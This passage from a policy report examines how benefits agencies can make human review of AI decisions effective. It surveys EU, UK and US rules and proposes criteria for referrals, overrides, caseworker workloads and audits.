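The Tempe operator had more authority than the hotline staff and was trained for exactly the situation she faced. Competence and authority are the easiest of the five to document, with a certificate and a job description. An organisation could therefore have complete paperwork for a reviewer who has no time or no reason to look at the cases.

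The hotline staff had to take the call whatever the tool showed, whereas the car in Tempe kept driving even when its operator, who could have watched the road, didn't. When a job can go smoothly for weeks without the reviewer doing any of it, the organisation has to give the reviewer a reason to keep checking. Uber could have done this by monitoring its operators with the cameras it had, but it rarely used them.

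These cases can't show which of the five conditions matters most. The failures became known because of their bad outcomes, and reviewers elsewhere may have worked under the same conditions without an accident. But an agency can check some of the conditions before anything goes wrong, and time is the simplest to check. If a proper review of a claim takes five minutes and a caseworker is expected to handle 200 claims a day, the reviews would take almost 17 hours, so the caseworker will have to approve most claims unread.

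## What laws and standards require, and how to write override criteria

Laws on human review mostly cover the reviewer's competence, information and authority. Few limit a reviewer's workload, and none of those discussed here sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. An agency that wants its reviewers to catch errors therefore needs to write its own criteria.

### The EU's AI Act

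The AI Act puts its strictest duties on high-risk uses, which include public authorities' decisions about who may receive essential benefits. Article 14 requires the provider, the organisation that develops the system, to design it so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, notice faults, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely.

Article 26 applies to the deployer, here the benefits agency. The agency must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to pose a risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

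These duties make overrides possible, but nobody has to show that reviewers catch errors. The trial with trained physicians in Pakistan suggests that being aware of automation bias is only weak protection against it. "Support" could include enough time for each case, but the Act doesn't define the term.

The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The checks must be separate because a second person who copies the first catches no more errors. Requiring two confirmations catches more wrong matches but also rejects more correct ones, as in the earlier example of two readers who can each override the AI. That tradeoff is worthwhile if a wrong match could get someone arrested. EU or national law can waive the requirement for policing,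 migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

An amending law, in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefit decisions and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The technical standards were also late. In 2025, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were still drafting prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight, and the international bodies ISO and IEC were still drafting ISO/IEC 42105, guidance on human oversight. An agency should check the current status of either standard before citing it in a contract.

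Once the EU has formally adopted a European standard for the Act, authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard complies with the requirements it covers. This presumption helps a provider show compliance with Article 14, but it doesn't cover the agency's own duties under Article 26.

### "Meaningful human involvement"

EU data protection law already restricts significant decisions that a computer makes alone. Rijo notes in *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026) that refusing a social benefit counts as significant and that a token review doesn't exempt the decision. The EU's highest court has ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. An agency whose caseworkers nearly always follow a purchased risk score could face the same argument.

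In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million for automatically suspending drivers' accounts. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the Dutch authority found that no human intervened in these decisions, which stopped drivers from earning. The CNIL, the French regulator, had passed on complaints from more than 170 drivers. Uber said it would appeal and that its policies include human reviews, as Sterling reported in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

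The UK has replaced its general ban on solely automated significant decisions with a more permissive rule, in force since 5 February 2026. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. An agency may usually make such decisions, but it must explain them to the claimant, let the claimant comment on and contest them, and provide human review on request.

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives draft criteria for human reviewers. They should assess the decision before it takes effect, be able to influence it, and have the discretion and authority to change it. They should also understand the system and consider the data behind the decision. Spot checks aren't enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement.

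If an agency's referral threshold sends 10% of claims to caseworkers, the agency makes solely automated decisions on the other 90% and owes those claimants the safeguards. The rules are stricter for decisions that use health data. An agency that used such data to decide disability claims would need either each claimant's explicit consent or both a recognised public-interest ground and a law that requires or authorises the decisions.

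For a review after a complaint, the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) recommends giving the reviewer all the data the system used and any new evidence from the claimant. The agency must respond within one month, or three if the case is complex.

The UK test gives agencies a reason to overstate their reviewers' role, because meaningful involvement frees them from the safeguards. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) notes that many organisations describe their systems as decision support, and cites a survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs and 67% reported significant checking. These answers don't show how many errors the checks caught. If a caseworker glances at a refusal for two seconds and the agency calls that meaningful, the claimant has not had a proper human review and may lose the right to one.

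The ICO's guidance was still a draft in November 2026, with the final version scheduled for winter 2026. Courts will also have to take into account a forthcoming statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which is not expected to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. Ministers can also change the test for meaningful human involvement. Under the *Data Protection Act 2018*, which has parallel rules for law enforcement, they can declare by regulation that certain cases do or don't meet it, and the UK GDPR includes a similar power.

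### American rules

California's rules on automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027. They cover businesses, so they wouldn't apply to a public benefits agency, but their definition of human involvement is useful. Under that definition, the reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

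Several US states have also passed laws on insurance denials. Under Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in mid-2026, a health insurer's medical director must individually review each denial based on medical necessity. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from another person or a program. California's SB 1120 also requires the reviewing professional to be competent in the specific clinical issues. Laws like these would prohibit doctors from approving denials in batches, as Cigna's doctors allegedly did. But they set no minimum review time, so a doctor could still spend only a few seconds on each file.

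### Where the texts are silent

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, published a more detailed voluntary tool for assessing oversight in May 2026, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. The table compares how the checklist and the laws address measured performance and the five conditions from the incident investigations.

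| | EU AI Act | UK (ICO draft) | California | Arizona | EDPS checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Information** | Reviewer can interpret the output | Data behind the decision | Output and other relevant information | Individual review | Reasons for each decision |
| **Time** | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Maximum workload per shift |
| **Competence** | Competence and training | Training and qualifications | Can interpret the output | Medical director | Qualified in the field |
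| **Authority** | Can override and stop | Can change the decision | Can change the decision | Independent judgement | Can override, and stop without reprisal |
| **Incentive** | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Oversight results go to management |
| **Measured performance** | No minimum | No minimum | No minimum | No minimum | Error detection rate, but no minimum |

The checklist also includes independent review of high-stakes decisions by a second person, a written process for settling disagreements, regular practice without the AI, and planted errors. It suggests auditing a sample of decisions, for example 10%. A percentage is a poor way to set the sample size, because precision depends mainly on the number of decisions audited. A 10% sample would be only 20 decisions out of 200, but 100,000 out of a million, which is far more than needed.

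### Fixed rules and reviewer discretion

Fixed rules are easier to test than reviewers' discretion, and they treat similar claimants alike. They can also prevent bad overrides, like those most judges made in the bail study. But the AI already applies the agency's rules, so a reviewer adds most by noticing something the rules or the data leave out, as the hotline staff did when they knew a family's real history. Written rules can't list all such facts in advance.

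Giving reviewers discretion without guidance or support also causes problems. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a Polish system that sorted job seekers into three groups to decide how much help they received. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to step in. Some local managers discouraged overrides or banned them.

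The agency should probably set firm rules for the procedure and leave caseworkers room for judgement on the decision. Rules can determine which claims go to a caseworker, the order in which the caseworker sees the material, and what goes in the record. For the decision, the agency can list the usual grounds for an override and let caseworkers add others in writing. In the UK, a list that allowed no other grounds might leave reviewers without the discretion that the ICO expects.

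The Swedish breast-screening trial used a mixed rule of this kind for the highest-risk 1% of women. The rule set a strong default but still let radiologists use their judgement. No experiment discussed here directly compares fixed and open override grounds, so this division rests mostly on judgement.

### When a claim must go to a caseworker

The criteria below are for an AI that recommends granting or refusing each claim. The "Basis" column shows which rules rest on evidence, calculation or law and which rest on judgement.

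| Trigger | Rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | The AI's estimated error probability is above 3% for a refusal or 26% for a grant | Calculation, but the costs are judgement |
| Unfamiliar input | A benefit rule has changed since training, or the AI has rarely seen this kind of document or household | Follows from how models learn; "rarely" is judgement |
| Severe or irreversible effect | The AI would refuse or stop money that the household needs for rent, food or care | Calculation; the list of effects is judgement |
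| Conflicting evidence | Two records disagree about income, savings or who lives in the household | Evidence from Michigan |
| Complaint | The claimant asks for a person or sends new evidence | Law in the UK; judgement elsewhere |

The two confidence thresholds use the earlier figures: 500 for a wrong refusal, 100 for a wrong grant, 10 for a review and a 4% error rate for caseworkers. Refusals need a much lower threshold because a wrong refusal by the AI counts as 500, while most of the mistakes a caseworker could make in reviewing a refusal are wrong grants, which count as 100. The reverse is true for grants.

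Unequal costs also justify the trigger for severe effects. If a wrong refusal could make a family lose its home, and that loss is valued at 50,000, the threshold for refusals falls to about 0.03%, which in practice means reviewing every refusal. The threshold can fall below the caseworkers' own error rate here because wrongly granting a claim still costs only 100.

Conflicting records need a separate trigger for human review because the AI may give a high-confidence answer despite the conflict. The EDPS gives a similar example of a welfare system that hands a claim to a person when income records contradict what the claimant declared. Michigan could have caught many of its wrong fraud findings with a rule that sent every mismatch between averaged wages and the claimant's dates of work to a person with the actual payslips.

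### Who decides, and in what order

| Point | Rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A caseworker who has passed a scored test with many wrong recommendations | Evidence that titles and training are unreliable guides |
| Complaints | A qualified caseworker who hasn't worked on the claim | Qualification: ICO draft. New person: judgement |
| Seen first | The original documents and the data the AI used | Mixed evidence |
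| Seen second | The AI's recommendation, reasons and error probability, after the caseworker has recorded a decision | Mixed evidence |
| Workload | At most 40 reviews a day | Arithmetic, from an assumed ten minutes each |
| No answer | A supervisor gets the claim after three working days. No refusal takes effect without a review | Three days: judgement. Review first: ICO draft |
| Disagreement | A second caseworker decides without seeing either answer | Calculation |
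| Severe refusals | Two caseworkers must separately confirm them | Calculation, and the AI Act's rule for biometric matches |
| Stopping the AI | Any caseworker can pause it for one type of claim, without reprisal | Judgement, in line with the EDPS |
| Records | Log accepted claims as well as overrides, and keep the log until the time for appeal has passed | Accepted claims: evidence. Storage period: judgement |

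Experiments that had people judge a case before seeing the AI's answer had mixed results, but the agency needs those first judgements to find disagreements with the AI. Suppose the AI is right on 90% of 1,000 referred claims, each caseworker is right on 96%, and their mistakes are independent. The first caseworker and the AI will disagree on 132 claims. If a second caseworker settles those, about 9 decisions will be wrong, compared with 40 if one caseworker decided every claim alone. The extra reviews cost 1,320. The real gain will be smaller because referred claims tend to be hard for both caseworkers and the AI, so their mistakes will overlap more than this example assumes.

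At ten minutes each, 40 reviews take 6 hours and 40 minutes. The agency should time some careful reviews and change the cap if ten minutes is wrong. It should also stop adding claims to a caseworker's queue once the cap is reached, so that managers can't ignore the limit on busy days.

The default for unanswered claims is harder to choose. Suppose the AI proposes a refusal with a 7% chance of being wrong. Letting it stand has a lower expected cost (7% of 500, or 35) than granting the claim (93% of 100, or 93). But if a caseworker's silence counts as approval, the agency can save money by employing too few caseworkers, and its refusals become solely automated. Under the criteria, the claim therefore stays open and any existing payments continue.

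A new claimant has no existing payments, so a long delay has much the same effect as a refusal. The agency could make an interim payment after ten working days. If it can recover most of a mistaken payment, reducing the loss from each one from 100 to 20, the expected loss is 18.6 from paying and still 35 from refusing. The figure of 20 should include the harm of demanding money back from a poor household, which may be considerable.

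A caseworker can pause the AI for only one type of claim, so that a pause doesn't halt the whole agency. A good reason to pause would be several errors with the same unexplained cause, such as zeros where a family has a record. Caseworkers then decide claims of that type without the AI until a manager has found and fixed the cause. The agency should also have an official on duty who can stop the entire system.

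### What justifies an override

| Reason | Does it justify an override? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A document shows a fact that the AI lacked or misread | Yes | Evidence |
| The AI applied a written rule wrongly | Yes | Law |
| No rule covers the situation | Yes, and policy staff must write one | Judgement |
| The law allows an exception for hardship and the facts fit | Yes | Law |
| The caseworker reads the same facts differently | Only if the second caseworker agrees | Calculation |
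| The answer feels wrong, but the caseworker can't say why | No, but a second caseworker should look | Limited evidence |
| The claimant's ethnicity, accent or neighbourhood | No | Law and evidence |
| A fraud case in the news | No | Evidence from one city |
| A target for speed or savings | No | Evidence from investigations |

The strongest ground for an override is a fact that the AI didn't have and that someone else can easily check, such as the sister's letter in the joint-account claim. If the new fact leaves the answer uncertain, the earlier cut-offs apply (17% for overturning a refusal, 83% for overturning a grant), but few people can judge probabilities that finely. The agency could instead tell caseworkers to give claimants the benefit of a serious doubt and to refuse only on clear evidence.

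A feeling that the AI is wrong is a poor reason to override it, judging by the endoscopists in the Barrett's study. But experienced people sometimes notice a problem before they can describe it, so having the caseworker send the claim to a colleague is safer than telling them to ignore the feeling.

The bail study supports two of the exclusions, because demographic factors and news of an unrelated crime seemed to sway the judges whose overrides did harm. A newspaper story about benefit fraud could sway caseworkers in the same way.

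Targets can do more damage because they affect every claim. In Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, a computer compared tax records with the income welfare recipients had reported and sent debt notices when they differed. According to the EDPS, staff were formally responsible for checking the notices but processed many without proper review because managers rewarded volume. The EDPS also cites an experiment with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, who were no more likely to follow fair AI recommendations than unfair ones and tended to put their company's interests first. Banning targets as a reason for an override won't help much if managers still set them.

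### Results that change the arrangement

An agency that never revises its criteria will end up reviewing the wrong claims as the AI, the rules and the staff change. It should decide in advance which results will lead it to revise the criteria.

| Result | Change | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Audits show an error rate clearly above the threshold for one kind of unreviewed claim | Refer all claims of that kind | Calculation |
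| Audits show an error rate clearly below the threshold for one kind of reviewed claim | Stop mandatory review of that kind, where the law allows, and keep auditing | Calculation |
| Caseworkers catch fewer than 60% of seeded errors | Cut the workload, then check the information and training | Judgement |
| Review costs more than the harm it prevents | End routine review, where the law allows | Calculation |
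| The AI and caseworkers together do worse than caseworkers alone | Stop using the AI | Judgement |

"Clearly" means that the whole 95% interval lies on one side of the 3% threshold. If auditors find 18 errors among 300 randomly chosen refusals, the true rate is probably between 3.8% and 9.3%, so the agency should refer all refusals of that kind. If they find 2, the rate is probably between 0.2% and 2.4%, and the agency can relax review. If they find 9, the interval includes the threshold, so the agency changes nothing until it has more data. Without a rule like this, managers might tighten and relax review every month in response to chance.

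Review can stop being worthwhile even if overrides still do more good than harm. Suppose caseworkers review 1,000 refusals at a cost of 10,000 and make 50 overrides, 30 of them right. The right ones prevent harm of 15,000 and the wrong ones cost 2,000, so review is worth 3,000 more than it costs. A better version of the AI then leaves fewer errors to catch, and only 15 of 35 overrides are right. The benefit is now 7,500 minus 2,000, or 5,500, well below the cost of reviewing, so the agency should review only the riskier refusals. UK claimants would still have the right to ask for human review.

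The comparison in the table's last row needs a lot of data. Suppose caseworkers alone are right on 96% of claims. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the AI has lowered this to 93%, the agency needs about 900 randomly assigned claims in each group. A small agency may take a year to collect them. In the meantime, it should stop using the AI if a serious fault appears, without waiting for a statistically significant result.

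A high rate of successful complaints is another warning sign, and the ICO advises organisations to look for faults in the system when reviewers regularly reverse contested decisions. But the rate can't replace an audit, because claimants choose which decisions to contest. If 100 of 5,000 refused claimants complain and 40 win, at least 0.8% of refusals were wrong, but the true figure could be far higher.

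### Whether a duty to review protects bad systems

Even well-written criteria could make it easier to defend a system that the agency should never have bought. Ben Green makes this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveys 41 such policies. He finds that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, but argues that the policies still make faulty algorithms seem acceptable because governments and vendors can point to the person in charge. That person may then get the blame when something goes wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) also argue that oversight duties can legitimise poor systems and shift blame to reviewers.

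Many of the experiments with wrong advice support the first part of Green's argument. The EDPS illustrates the second part with Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments and sometimes suggested unsafe ones. Its makers relied on doctors to catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time to challenge the system or didn't understand it well enough.

Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm and show evidence that its reviewers can do the job, and that the public then have a chance to examine and approve the plan. He doesn't conclude that governments should remove the reviewers and let the algorithms decide. The EDPS discusses a similar proposal by Laux, who starts from distrust of reviewers when designing institutions. Laux's proposal includes rotating the people who oversee a system, using several people instead of one, publishing tests of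 how well oversight works, and letting people challenge the results in court.

One reply is that approval in advance can't correct an individual claim. A panel might examine the benefits AI for a year without learning that one claimant's savings belong to her sister. Someone has to look at that claim. The hotline staff in Allegheny County showed that reviewers can catch serious faults when they have independent information. This is a good reason to keep reviewers, but their presence may still make a poor system look safe.

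Green's objection applies less strongly to the AI Act, which makes human oversight one of several duties. The provider must also manage risks and meet requirements on data and accuracy, and a reviewer can't legally make up for a failure to do so. The objection applies more strongly to the UK test, because a reviewer whose involvement counts as meaningful can remove some of the claimant's safeguards, and the agency doesn't have to measure whether the reviewer catches errors. Requiring an agency to publish its catch rate before it claims meaningful involvement would answer much of the objection.

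Who gets blamed for an error depends partly on how the agency investigates it. The EDPS recommends looking for the root cause of a failure instead of a scapegoat. When a caseworker at the benefits agency misses an error, the agency should first examine the AI, the documents on the screen and the number of claims in the queue that day. Managers can still discipline a caseworker who had enough time but ignored the file. But if they punish every missed error, caseworkers will probably override more correct decisions to protect themselves.

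If a system needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm, the EDPS also says that an agency shouldn't put it into production until the agency has dealt with the risks. This would prevent an agency from relying on caseworkers to correct a bad model's mistakes indefinitely. It would also have been a good reason to stop Michigan's system early.

It is hard to decide which interventions should count when judging whether they are frequent. Referrals shouldn't, because an AI that decides simple claims and passes 20% to caseworkers may be working as intended, and the EDPS wants systems to hand over cases they can't handle. Unnecessary overrides shouldn't count either, since they may reflect cautious or poorly informed reviewers. That leaves correct overrides, but reviewers who miss most errors make few of those, so a bad system with inattentive reviewers would pass.

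The agency should therefore judge the AI by its audited error rate, including errors that nobody caught, and compare it with caseworkers' error rate without the AI. An AI that errs on 10% of claims is a poor choice if caseworkers err on 4%. It might be acceptable in an office with a long backlog where hurried staff err on 15%, though hiring more staff might be better. The agency can make this comparison before launch, in a trial where only the caseworkers' decisions take effect. If the AI does badly in the trial, the agency should fix or reject it before asking anyone to review its decisions.
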